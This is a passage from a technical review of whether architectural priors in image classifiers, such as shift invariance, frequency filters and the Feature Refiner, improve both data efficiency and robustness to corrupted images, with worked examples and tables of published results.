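Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers, and $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions that the symmetry rules out for the weights. A correct symmetry therefore helps most when it rules out many directions and there are few examples. Suppose there are 100 inputs, 201 examples and a noise variance of 1. If reordering the inputs never changes the answer, all the weights must be equal, which rules out 99 directions and reduces the error by 0.99. If the only symmetry is that one input's sign does not matter, only one direction is ruled out and the error falls by 0.01. With 1,101 examples, the reduction from the reordering symmetry drops from 0.99 to about 0.1.

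In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) analyse more flexible models, including simplified networks whose first-layer weights stay random. To fit a polynomial of degree $\ell$ in the values of $d$ pixels, an ordinary model needs more than about $d^{\ell}$ examples, while one with built-in invariance to shifts needs more than about $d^{\ell-1}$. Invariance therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of $d$, or roughly a thousand for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. This result describes how the requirements grow in high dimensions and does not predict the reduction for a particular dataset. The analysis also leaves out locality, the other main prior in a CNN.

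In the same analysis, an ordinary kernel model (the limit that some very wide networks approach) achieves exactly the same saving when its training set includes every shifted copy of each image. The two methods produce the same function, so they must be equally accurate on every corrupted image. In this setting, building a prior into the architecture adds no robustness beyond what data augmentation can provide. But averaging an ordinary model's outputs over shifts after training brings no significant improvement.

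Elesedy and Zaidi's argument extends to some corruptions, although none of these results concerns corruption. Averaging a predictor over a correct symmetry removes a component that only adds error. This also holds on corrupted inputs if the corruption respects the symmetry. Pixel noise of equal strength everywhere respects left-right mirroring, so averaging predictions over mirror images cannot increase the squared error on noisy photographs. The guarantee does not cover dirt on the left side of a lens, because that breaks the symmetry.

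### When the prior does not fit the task

Suppose the label records whether a single bright pixel is in the left or right half of an image. A fully shift-invariant network has to give the same answer for every position, so it scores 50% however many images it trains on. A fully connected network can learn the task once it has enough examples of different positions. The prior that made convolution efficient in the adjacent-pixels task is useless here. (Practical CNNs are only approximately shift-invariant, so they would do better than 50%.)

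Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, calculate the cost of a wrong symmetry. If a network must treat a group of images alike, the best it can do is give them all their most common label. In their experiment, a network receives two pictures of three toy ducks and has to identify which of eight rotations turns the first arrangement into the second. One version of the task reverses the sign of the rotation when the yellow duck is to the left of the orange one, so turning both pictures can change the correct answer. A rotation-invariant network can still get the labels for 0° and 180° right, since reversing them changes nothing. For the other six it can be right only half the time. Its maximum accuracy is therefore

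$$\tfrac{2}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{6}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 62.5\%$$

An ordinary CNN beat the rotation-invariant network on this version. But an inexact symmetry was not always harmful. When the camera viewed the ducks at an angle, rotating the picture no longer matched rotating the ducks, and it produced images unlike any in the dataset. The constraint then contradicted no real example, and the invariant network learned more from small training sets than the CNN did.

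A constraint on images outside the dataset cannot lower accuracy on a clean test, but it can affect accuracy on corrupted images, because corruption also moves images outside the dataset. The constraint might be right or wrong for those images, and clean accuracy doesn't show which.

### A worked example with Gaussian noise

A small model makes it possible to separate these effects. Each input has 100 dimensions and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The average input is $m$ for the class labelled +1 and $-m$ for the class labelled −1, where $m$ has length 2. Every dimension also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier multiplies each of 20 training examples by its label and averages the results to get a weight vector $w$. It then assigns a new input $x$ to the positive class if $w\cdot x$ is positive. When the noise in the test inputs has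 standard deviation $\sigma$, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m}{\sigma\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On average, $w\cdot m$ equals the squared length of $m$, which is 4. The expected squared length of $w$ is 4 plus the noise left after averaging, which is 1/20 in each of 100 dimensions, so it is 4 + 5 = 9. Using these expected values as an approximation gives a clean accuracy of $\Phi(4/3)$, or about 91%.

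Now suppose a second classifier has a prior that tells it which 10 dimensions contain the whole of $m$, and it ignores the other 90. The squared length of its $w$ is only 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, and its clean accuracy is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{4.5})$, or about 97%. Corruption that raises the noise equally in all dimensions at test time gives these results:

| Noise at test time (standard deviation) | All 100 dimensions | Correct 10 dimensions |
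|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 90.9% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 68.1% |

The restricted classifier is more accurate than the other classifier at every noise level. When the noise rises to 2, the restricted classifier loses 14 points of accuracy and the other loses 16. When the noise rises to 4, they lose 29 and 28. Accuracy cannot fall much below 50% here, so the classifier that starts with higher accuracy can lose more points.

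The prior reduces the data needed tenfold. The restricted classifier reaches 97% accuracy with 20 examples, while the unrestricted one needs 200, because the total noise in $w$ is the same at 100/200 as at 10/20. With 200 examples, the unrestricted classifier also matches the restricted one's accuracy at every other noise level, so the prior improves robustness only by improving clean accuracy.

A partly wrong prior can produce a different result. Suppose the 10 chosen dimensions hold only three quarters of the squared length of $m$, and the other 90 hold the rest. For the restricted classifier, $w\cdot m$ is now 3 and the squared length of $w$ is 3.5, so its clean accuracy is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{3.5})$, or 94.6%. This still beats the unrestricted classifier's 90.9%, so anyone choosing by clean accuracy would keep the prior.

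Next, suppose a corruption adds noise of variance 15 to only those 10 dimensions, raising the variance of each to 16. The restricted classifier uses only these dimensions, so its accuracy falls to $\Phi(3/(4\sqrt{3.5}))$, or 65.6%. For the unrestricted classifier, the squared length of $w$ is 3.5 in the noisy dimensions and 5.5 in the others. Its output noise therefore has variance 16 × 3.5 + 5.5 = 61.5, and its accuracy is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{61.5})$, or 69.5%. The unrestricted classifier was less accurate on clean data but is about four points more accurate under this corruption.

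Changing one condition at a time shows what causes the reversal:

| Share of $m$'s squared length in the chosen 10 dimensions | Dimensions with noise of standard deviation 4 | All 100 dimensions | Chosen 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All 100 | 63.1% | 68.1% |
| All | Chosen 10 only | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Three quarters | All 100 | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Three quarters | Chosen 10 only | 69.5% | 65.6% |

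The restricted classifier does worse than the unrestricted one only when its prior is partly wrong and the corruption is concentrated in the dimensions it kept. If those dimensions contain all the signal, the other 90 can't help. If the noise is equal in all dimensions, the discarded signal is too weak to offset the difficulty of learning 90 extra weights from 20 examples.

The partly wrong prior can also make the classifier more robust. If the same total extra noise falls on the other 90 dimensions, the restricted classifier's accuracy stays at 94.6%, while the unrestricted one's drops to 82.6%. Whether a prior that improves data efficiency also improves robustness therefore depends on how well it fits the signal and on which dimensions the corruption affects.

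Matching the two classifiers on clean accuracy shows the harm from the partly wrong prior more clearly. The unrestricted classifier matches the restricted one's clean accuracy of 94.6% with 45 examples. Under noise in the chosen 10 dimensions, it then scores 70.6%, five points more than the restricted classifier. The prior also reduces the amount of data needed, and this benefit had hidden part of the harm.

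### Corruptions as high and low frequencies

For real images, frequency provides a rough equivalent of the division into 10 useful dimensions and 90 others. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each of which is one dimension of the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. A filter that removes some of these patterns restricts a network much as the prior restricted the Gaussian classifier.

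Corruptions differ in the frequencies they affect. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference between clean and corrupted images at each frequency. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it is much stronger relative to the image at high ones. Many kinds of blur also change mainly the high frequencies, while fog and changes in contrast mostly affect the low ones.

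To test whether this matters, Yin and colleagues placed a fixed filter in front of a network and trained it on the filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones. Their ResNet-50 had the following accuracies on ImageNet, averaged over the five severities for each corruption:

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
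| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

As the Gaussian example would suggest, discarding high frequencies improves accuracy on blur and noise but reduces it on fog and contrast, and discarding the lowest frequencies does the reverse. On CIFAR-10, a low-pass filter raised accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 88% and lowered it on contrast from 82% to 69%. However, a high-pass filter lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on fog and contrast too, though by less than on blur and noise.

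Both filters lowered clean accuracy, because the frequencies they removed contained useful information. Networks can exceed 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only high-frequency detail that people can barely see. So neither filter is a prior that improves clean performance with a full training set. A low-pass filter might still help a network that has only a few hundred images, if fine detail is harder to learn from than broad shape, but these experiments do not test that. Anti-aliasing filters restrict high frequencies more mildly, by smoothing a network's features before it samples them more coarsely.

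Changing the training data can produce the same trade-off. When Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images, accuracy on shot noise in CIFAR-10-C rose from 68% to 92%, but accuracy on fog fell from 90% to 72%. The network came to rely more on low frequencies even though its architecture was unchanged. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) likewise found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture. A network's weaknesses are therefore hard to predict from its layers alone.

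Frequency alone does not explain robustness either. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that matched fog's strength at every frequency, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because much of the information in natural images is at low frequencies. Fog also lightens whole regions together and reduces the contrast within them, a structure that the matched noise lacks.

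### Invariance and the margin between classes

A prior can also affect robustness by changing the margin, the gap between the classes on either side of a classifier's decision boundary. If an image is close to the boundary, a small change is enough to push it across.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One class contains a single image, a white dot on a grey background, and the other contains the same image with a black dot. With grey as 0, white as +1 and black as −1, a linear classifier can separate the two images with a margin of 2. A shift-invariant linear classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the average brightness. A single dot barely changes that average, and the margin shrinks to $2/\sqrt{d}$ for an image of $d$ pixels. For 28 by 28 pixels, that is one twenty-eighth of the original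 margin.

An attacker can exploit the small margin by changing every pixel very slightly. Singla and colleagues proved that certain infinitely wide networks learn the same linear boundaries and found the predicted weakness in a real CNN.

In this example, the smaller margin also reduces accuracy under random noise. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel of a 28 by 28 image. The classifier that uses only the dot's pixel is almost always right, since the dot is ten standard deviations from grey. For the shift-invariant classifier, the distance to the boundary is only 1/28, while the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its accuracy is $\Phi(0.357)$, or about 64%. This weakness comes from averaging as well as invariance. A rule that compared the brightest pixel with the darkest would also be shift-invariant, but it would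 almost always be right under this noise.

The example favours the unconstrained classifier because the dot never moves. Invariance to shifts therefore has no benefit, and it makes the classifier discard the dot's position, the most useful information in the image. If the dot could appear anywhere, a linear classifier without the constraint would also have to give all pixels similar weights and would have the same small margin.

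Experiments on real images suggest that the effect on adversarial attacks extends beyond toy examples. Singla and colleagues varied the padding around images of handwritten digits, which made a single-layer CNN more or less shift-invariant without changing its filters. As padding increased, the share of shifted digits that kept their predicted label rose from 18% to 98%, and the network became easier to attack. This is better evidence than a comparison of large, unrelated networks, which differ in many other ways.

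Whether shift invariance makes a classifier more or less robust depends on the data. In one synthetic dataset, each class consisted of random patterns whose shifted copies spread through the whole space. An attacker had to change an image by an average distance of 0.033 to fool a CNN, compared with 0.113 for a fully connected network. In another dataset, the patterns were waves, and shifting a wave produces only a combination of patterns already in the class. The CNN was harder to fool on this dataset, requiring an average change of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for the fully connected network. Both results are for 50 patterns per class. Invariance seems to reduce robustness when it adds many new patterns that the classifier has to keep apart.

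These findings concern adversarial attacks and do not transfer directly to common corruptions. Singla and colleagues found AlexNet more resistant to attack than later CNNs, which are more shift-invariant. Yet ResNet-50 has a much lower mean corruption error (mCE) than AlexNet. A network with a small worst-case margin can still perform well on average if few random corruptions push an image in the vulnerable direction.

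Invariance can also be useful when the feature it discards contains no information about the class. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, finds that deep networks strongly tend to become invariant to features that do not help separate the training classes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, exploits this tendency. The resulting invariances proved useful in tasks with little data. This is some evidence that robustness and data efficiency can have a common cause, although here the cause was the training method rather than the architecture.

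### Learning from corrupted training inputs

Both classifiers in the Gaussian example learned from clean data, which contain no information about which dimensions a corruption will damage. In the case where the partly wrong prior failed, a classifier that knew both $m$ and the noise level in each dimension could reach 86%, mainly by giving little weight to the 10 dimensions that the prior had selected. Training on corrupted inputs is one way to give a classifier some information about the noise.

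A 2026 analysis of heavy training corruption arrives at almost the same classifier as the Gaussian example. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* studies fully connected networks trained on images in which random values replace a share $p$ of the pixels. In the limit of very wide networks and very heavy corruption, the network compares a test image $x$ with the average clean training image of each class, and chooses the class $i$ with the highest score:

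$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\left(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k-\bar{x}_k\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}^{\,i}_k$ is the average value of pixel $k$ in class $i$, and $\bar{x}_k$ is its average over all classes. The network never receives the clean images, but the random replacements largely cancel out over many examples and leave a faint copy of each class average. With two classes whose averages are $m$ and $-m$, this is the rule from the Gaussian example.

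The rule is the same for any number of layers and a wide range of nonlinear steps, so these choices make little difference to what the network learns under very heavy corruption. In experiments on handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters, networks of finite width followed the rule closely when at least 90% of the pixels were random. With less corruption, they began to learn something more complex. All the networks were fully connected, so the experiments do not show whether a CNN would behave the same way.

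The analysis also predicts how corruption and training set size trade off. For $N$ training images in $C$ classes, the strength of the class signal relative to the noise grows as

$$\text{SNR} \sim (1-p)^2\, d\,\frac{N}{C}$$

If the share of intact pixels falls from 10% to 5%, a network needs four times as many images to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. Experiments at $p = 0.97$ supported the predicted dependence on $N$ and $d$, with a fitted slope of 1.03 compared to the predicted 1.

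More dimensions help here because the experiments increased $d$ by enlarging the images, so each new pixel carried some information about the digit. In the Gaussian example with the correct prior, more dimensions hurt because the 90 extra ones contained only noise. An architecture that reduces the number of dimensions therefore saves data only if it removes mostly noise.

The same paper varied the corruption of training and test images separately, using handwritten digits. Accuracy was highest when the training images were about as corrupted as the test images, so clean training images were best only for clean test images. When the test level was unknown, training with about 65% of the pixels replaced gave the best average accuracy over all levels. A designer has to choose an architectural prior before any of this information is available, so the prior can match the corruption only by luck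 or because the designer knows something about the camera and how it will be used.

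## A direct test: adding fully connected layers to convolutional networks

Kocsis and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) tested a single architectural change for both data efficiency and corruption robustness. They added a few fully connected layers to the end of standard CNNs and trained the networks on small sets of labelled images. The extra layers reduced the number of labels needed. They also raised accuracy on corrupted images when labels were very scarce, but with 5,000 labels or more, the standard network did slightly better on those images.

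### The Feature Refiner

Most of the experiments use ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN. Its convolutional layers, called the backbone, turn each image into 512 numbers, or features, and one fully connected layer converts these into a score for each class. Older CNNs such as VGG11 had several fully connected layers after the backbone. Designers later dropped the extra layers because networks trained on large datasets did about as well without them and needed far fewer weights. Kocsis and colleagues asked whether networks trained on small datasets also do as well without them.

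Their added module, the Feature Refiner, works as follows:

1. A linear layer reduces the 512 features to 64, which keeps the module small.
2. Two fully connected layers process the 64 features. They use ReLU, a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero.
3. Normalisation layers before and after this pair rescale each image's features to a standard mean and spread.
4. A final layer converts the 64 features into class scores.

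On CIFAR-10 the refiner adds 42,058 parameters to about 11.2 million, an increase of 0.38%. More than three quarters of the added parameters are in the first step.

A network with more parameters might do better simply because it can represent more functions. To rule this out, Kocsis and colleagues discard the refiner after training. During training, the network has two heads, the original output layer and the refiner, which receive the same 512 features. The loss is the sum of the two heads' losses. Normally, training would adjust the backbone to reduce both. Here, a "gradient gate" in front of the original head passes the features forward unchanged but sends no correction back, so the backbone learns only from the refiner's loss. The original head learns to classify whatever features the backbone produces.

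At test time, the network has the same layers and number of weights as an ordinary ResNet18, so any difference in accuracy must come from the values of the weights. Discarding the refiner barely affects accuracy, since the two heads never differed by more than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. The gate has a much larger effect. With 2,000 labels, the plain network reached 60.4% accuracy, the two-headed network without the gate reached 64.9%, and the two-headed network with the gate reached 70.5%.

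### Fewer labels for the same clean accuracy

Kocsis and colleagues trained each network five times at each training size, with only random cropping and mirroring as augmentation. With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the refiner raised average accuracy from 46.2% to 53.7%. The gain peaked at 10 percentage points with 2,000 labels, fell to 2 points with 5,000, and disappeared by 9,000. On CIFAR-100, the refiner raised accuracy from 38.1% to 43.7% with 5,000 labels, but the gain shrank to half a point with 14,000.

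Interpolating between the published averages shows that the plain ResNet18 needs about 3,200 labels to match what the refiner achieves with 2,000, and about 5,900 to match what it achieves with 5,000. The refiner therefore needs almost 40% fewer labels in the first case but only about 15% fewer in the second.

The refiner also helped three other CNNs. EfficientNet-B3 gained the most, rising from 34.4% to 59.6% with 2,000 labels. However, the plain EfficientNet-B3 varied by about nine points between runs, which suggests that it was training badly and had a lot of room to improve.

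VGG11 already ends in several fully connected layers. Replacing them with the refiner reduced the number of parameters by 67% but never changed accuracy by more than 0.8 points. The small change in accuracy supports the idea that the fully connected layers themselves cause the gain, because VGG11 already had them.

The gain was also absent on Caltech101, a set of larger photographs in 102 classes, when labels were scarcest. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 45.0% with 1,000 images, but rose by 0.7 points with 2,000 and by 1.4 with 3,000. A thousand images is about ten per class on Caltech101 and 100 per class on CIFAR-10. The refiner may therefore need a minimum number of examples of each class, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

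### Why extra layers might save data

A prior usually reduces the data a model needs by ruling out functions, but the refiner adds flexibility during training. Kocsis and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for this and offer only a speculation. With a single output layer, the backbone has to produce features that a linear rule can separate into classes, which may be too hard to learn from a few images. Extra layers relax this requirement and might help the backbone find better features.

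Their own experiments count against part of this explanation. After training, the original linear head does as well as the refiner, so the features end up linearly separable anyway. They also tried adding only one linear layer, with no nonlinearity. Two linear layers in a row can only compute what a single one could, yet this version reached 65.8% with 2,000 labels, achieving more than half of the refiner's total gain. The benefit must therefore come largely from how the extra layer changes training.

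*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) describes a mechanism that might apply. When several linear layers train together from balanced starting weights, each contributes equally to the overall scaling of each feature. If the best overall rule multiplies one feature by 9 and another by 1, two balanced layers will each multiply them by 3 and 1, so the weaker feature is still fairly prominent after the first layer. This helps if the training data give too little weight to a feature that matters later. The mathematics covers only linear models, and a ResNet18 backbone is far from linear. If the mechanism does apply, the refiner might sometimes preserve features that remain useful in corrupted images.

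### Results on corrupted images

Kocsis and colleagues then tested both versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10-C, averaging over all 19 corruption types and five severities:

| Training labels | Clean: plain | Clean: refiner | Corrupted: plain | Corrupted: refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 46.7% |
| 2,000 | 60.4% | 70.5% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| 3,000 | 69.2% | 76.8% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
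| 4,000 | 75.5% | 79.7% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| 5,000 | 80.2% | 82.3% | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 7,000 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 66.0% | 65.3% |

With up to 4,000 labels, the refiner is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. With 5,000, it is 2 points more accurate on clean images but 1.1 points less accurate on corrupted ones, so choosing by clean accuracy would mean picking the worse network for corrupted images. The refiner also loses more points to corruption than the other network at every training size.

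The gap of 1.1 points at 5,000 labels is only about one standard error, because each average has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points over five runs. But the plain network is also ahead on corrupted images at all five larger training sizes, by up to 2.3 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. These results are not fully independent, because each training set contains all the images in the smaller ones.

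Kocsis and colleagues number the severities from 0 to 4, so their severity 4 is severity 5 in the standard benchmark. In the standard numbering, the refiner's lead over the plain network, in percentage points, is:

| Training labels | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +7.5 | +7.2 | +6.1 | +4.7 |
| 2,000 | +10.1 | +8.4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |
| 3,000 | +7.6 | +4.6 | +3.5 | +1.6 |
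| 4,000 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| 5,000 | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| 7,000 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

As the corruption gets more severe, the refiner starts to fall behind at a smaller number of labels, from 7,000 at severity 1 down to 4,000 at severity 5.

Kocsis and colleagues describe the refiner as consistently better at low severities, but their results do not support this for larger training sets. An apparent copying error may have contributed to this claim. In the results for severity 2, the plain network's column repeats its averages over all severities, which makes the refiner look more than five points better with 5,000 labels. The overall average is the mean of the five severities, so the correct values can be calculated from it and the results for the other four. With 5,000 labels, this gives 68.7% for the plain network, slightly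 above the refiner's 68.2%.

### Comparing the networks at equal clean accuracy

With 2,000 labels, the refiner raises accuracy by 6.6 points on corrupted images, but it also raises accuracy by 10 points on clean ones. To separate the two effects, we can compare it with a plain network that reaches the same clean accuracy by training on more images. The published results include one near match. The refiner with 2,000 labels scores 70.5% on clean images and 58.1% on corrupted ones, and the plain network with 3,000 labels scores 69.2% and 58.1%.

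Interpolating between the plain network's results gives a closer match at each training size:

| Refiner's labels | Clean accuracy of both | Plain network's labels | Corrupted: refiner | Corrupted: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53.7% | 1,500 | 46.7% | 46.4% |
| 2,000 | 70.5% | 3,200 | 58.1% | 58.7% |
| 3,000 | 76.8% | 4,300 | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| 4,000 | 79.7% | 4,900 | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| 5,000 | 82.3% | 5,900 | 61.7% | 63.7% |
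| 7,000 | 84.5% | 7,300 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| 9,000 | 86.4% | 8,800 | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| 10,000 | 87.2% | 9,800 | 65.3% | 65.9% |

With 1,000 to 3,000 labels, the networks are almost equally accurate on corrupted images when compared at the same clean accuracy. The refiner's early advantage under corruption is therefore about what we would expect from its higher clean accuracy, with no sign of additional robustness. The refiner is still the better choice for someone with only 2,000 labels and poor-quality photographs to classify.

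With 4,000 or more labels, the refiner does 0.6 to 2.2 points worse than a plain network of equal clean accuracy. The largest differences are about two standard errors, so the deficit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

By contrast, *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a gain in corrupted accuracy that clean accuracy is unlikely to explain. Training a network to also predict how far each image had been rotated raised its accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5% on clean images and from 72.3% to 76.9% on corrupted ones. When Kocsis and colleagues' plain network was trained on 10,000 labels instead of 5,000, its corrupted accuracy rose by less than half a point for each point gained in clean accuracy. At a similar rate, a clean gain of 0.8 points would bring a corrupted gain of only about 0.4 points, not 4.6. However, the improvement came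 mainly from an extra training task rather than a change in architecture.

### Why the order might reverse

Kocsis and colleagues offer no explanation for the reversal, but their results for individual corruptions provide some clues. The next table shows the refiner's lead with 5,000 labels, first over a plain network with the same number of labels and then over one with the same clean accuracy:

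| Corruption | Same number of labels | Same clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | +5.4 | +1.0 |
| Fog | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Brightness | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Pixelation | −3.4 | −3.7 |
| Gaussian noise | −6.4 | −4.6 |
| Frosted glass blur | −8.6 | −5.8 |
| All 19 types | −1.1 | −2.0 |

The overall gap of about one point averages over large differences in both directions. The refiner is better on fog, contrast and brightness, and worse on most kinds of noise and blur, though the gap on impulse noise is less than one point. This pattern resembles the effect of Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies. The refiner may therefore lead the backbone to rely more on fine detail. That would help on clean photographs, where the detail is intact, and hurt when noise or blur has damaged it. Measuring each network's sensitivity to different frequencies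 would test this, but Kocsis and colleagues did not do so.

Another possible reason is that both networks get worse at handling noise as they learn from more clean images, and the refiner reaches that stage sooner. The plain network's accuracy on Gaussian noise peaks at 55.2% with 3,000 labels and falls to 42.7% with 10,000. The refiner's peaks at 58.2% with 2,000 labels and falls to 37.7% with 9,000. If this fully explained the gap, comparing the networks at equal clean accuracy would eliminate it. At 5,000 labels, that comparison only reduces the gap from 6.4 to 4.6 points, so faster learning seems to account for only part of the loss.

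The results for noise also vary a lot. With 10,000 labels, the refiner's accuracy on Gaussian noise rises back to 44.2%, slightly above the plain network's. The standard deviation for that result is 3.7 points, so it is hard to tell whether the recovery is real.

The decline under noise could also come from the additional weight updates instead of the additional images. Every CIFAR network made 200 passes through its training set, so a network with 10,000 labels received about ten times as many updates as one with 1,000. The title of *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) describes this kind of decline with further training. Training the networks for the same number of updates at every training-set size would separate the two explanations.

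### Whether the plain network was a fair baseline

The refiner's gain on clean images might come partly from poor training settings for the plain network. Kocsis and colleagues used the same settings for every CIFAR network at every training size, including a learning rate of 0.1, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, and a weight decay of 0.0005, which pulls the weights towards zero to discourage overfitting.

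In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) show how much the learning rate and weight decay can matter. They trained a wide variant of ResNet on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With settings very close to those of Kocsis and colleagues, it reached 48.0% accuracy. With a learning rate about 14 times lower and a weight decay about 14 times higher, it reached 58.2%. Tuning added about ten points, as much as the refiner's largest gain on ResNet18. The tuned network also did better with 500 images than the refiner did with 1,000, although it had a different architecture and trained for longer.

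The same problem affects much of the research on small datasets. *Image Classification With Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022), a larger benchmark, compared ten specialised methods with an ordinary network on five datasets, including skin lesions, satellite images and medieval manuscripts. Every method was tuned with the same number of trials. The ordinary network averaged 57.7% with default settings, worse than all ten specialised methods. After tuning, it averaged 70.2%, and only Harmonic Networks, which builds its filters from fixed wave patterns, clearly beat it, averaging 74%.

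Brigato and colleagues also compared their results with those in the original papers. Their versions of the specialised methods mostly scored about the same as published, but their ordinary networks scored much higher than the published baselines, by up to 29 points on a dataset of bird photographs. This suggests that researchers had often tuned their own methods but left the baselines at their default settings.

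Kocsis and colleagues used the same settings for every number of labels, taking them from an earlier study on choosing which images to label. The best settings change with the number of labels, but tuning for each one would take a lot of computation and, in their view, make the results harder to compare. Extensive tuning could also overfit the test set, because CIFAR's test labels are public. Both networks used the same settings, so the proposed method did not benefit from tuning that the baseline lacked.

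Comparing two networks under the same settings is still unfair if those settings suit one better than the other. Brigato and colleagues tuned settings without using the test set by holding back about 40% of the training images for validation. But a few hundred images give an unreliable estimate of which settings are best. For one method in the 2022 benchmark, the chosen settings scored about five points lower on CIFAR-10 than the best available.

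Some results suggest that the shared settings did not suit the plain networks. With 2,000 labels, the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 points for the plain ResNet18 and 0.6 with the refiner. For EfficientNet-B3 with 10,000 labels, it was 11.3 points without the refiner and 1.5 with it. A vision transformer also scored slightly higher than the plain ResNet18 with 1,000 labels, 47.9% against 46.2%, which is surprising for a design known to need a lot of data. However, the difference is within the variation between runs, and Kocsis and colleagues had selected the transformer from several designs for its performance on CIFAR.

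The refiner might therefore mainly make training more stable under unsuitable settings. That would still be useful, since few people with small datasets tune thoroughly, but its advantage could shrink or disappear against a well-tuned network. Neither benchmark by Brigato and colleagues included the refiner, so it is unknown how much tuning would reduce its advantage. Both benchmarks also used only clean images, so it is unclear whether tuning would remove the reversal under corruption. Stronger weight decay, for example, could change how much each network relies on fine detail.

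### What raised accuracy in open competitions

The VIPriors challenges, which Bruintjes and colleagues reviewed, ran from 2020 to 2023 and provide a different kind of evidence about small datasets, because entrants could combine many methods. The image classification challenge ran for the first three years, and its best entry reached 78.7% accuracy with 50 ImageNet photographs per class. That entry combined five types of model, including CNNs and transformers, with several kinds of augmentation. Brigato and colleagues' tuned ResNet-50 reached 45.0% in 2021 on a similar sample of ImageNet, and Harmonic Networks, the best architecture in their comparison, reached 46.4%.

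The winning entry also used different architectures and other training techniques, so its 34-point lead over the tuned ResNet-50 can't be attributed to ensembles and augmentation alone. But across the classification, detection and segmentation challenges, Bruintjes and colleagues found that entries with more types of model tended to score higher, as did those with more augmentation methods. They suggest that ensembles may work well because they combine several inductive biases. They also note that ensembles and augmentation are easier to implement than a new architecture, so these methods may dominate partly because entrants had time to try them.

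The final year offered a little more support for methods based on prior knowledge. *VIPriors 4* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to outline basketball players in photographs after training on only 184 images. The winning team's method for under-represented classes added 1.1 points to its score, more than its 0.8-point winning margin. Another team gained 3.7 points by using knowledge of basketball, for instance by cropping each picture to the court. But its model needed too much computation for the team to train it fully, and the team finished fourth.

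These competitions did not test corrupted images, but they matter here because heavy augmentation can also improve corruption robustness, as Mintun and colleagues showed. Kocsis and colleagues used only cropping and mirroring, so the refiner's effects might be smaller in a network that already uses stronger methods. In one preliminary experiment, they added the refiner to MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. With 250 labels, accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.6%. Accuracy was already high, so this is weak evidence that the refiner and MixMatch provide some of the same gains.

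### Designing a stronger test

A stronger test would tune the plain network and the refiner separately at every training size, using clean validation images held back from the training set. It would also draw several training samples at each size. Kocsis and colleagues used predefined samples and reported the variation between starting weights. That variation does not show how much the results depend on the choice of training images.

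The researchers could then plot corrupted accuracy against clean accuracy for every trained network and fit one curve to each architecture. The gap between the curves would measure how much robustness the refiner adds or removes. Fitting separate curves for noise, blur and fog would keep opposite effects from cancelling out.

Detecting a difference of one point would take many more than five runs. If the standard deviation is 1.7 points for each network, a one-point difference equals two standard errors at about 23 runs of each. That many runs is feasible on CIFAR-10 because the training sets contain only a few thousand small images.

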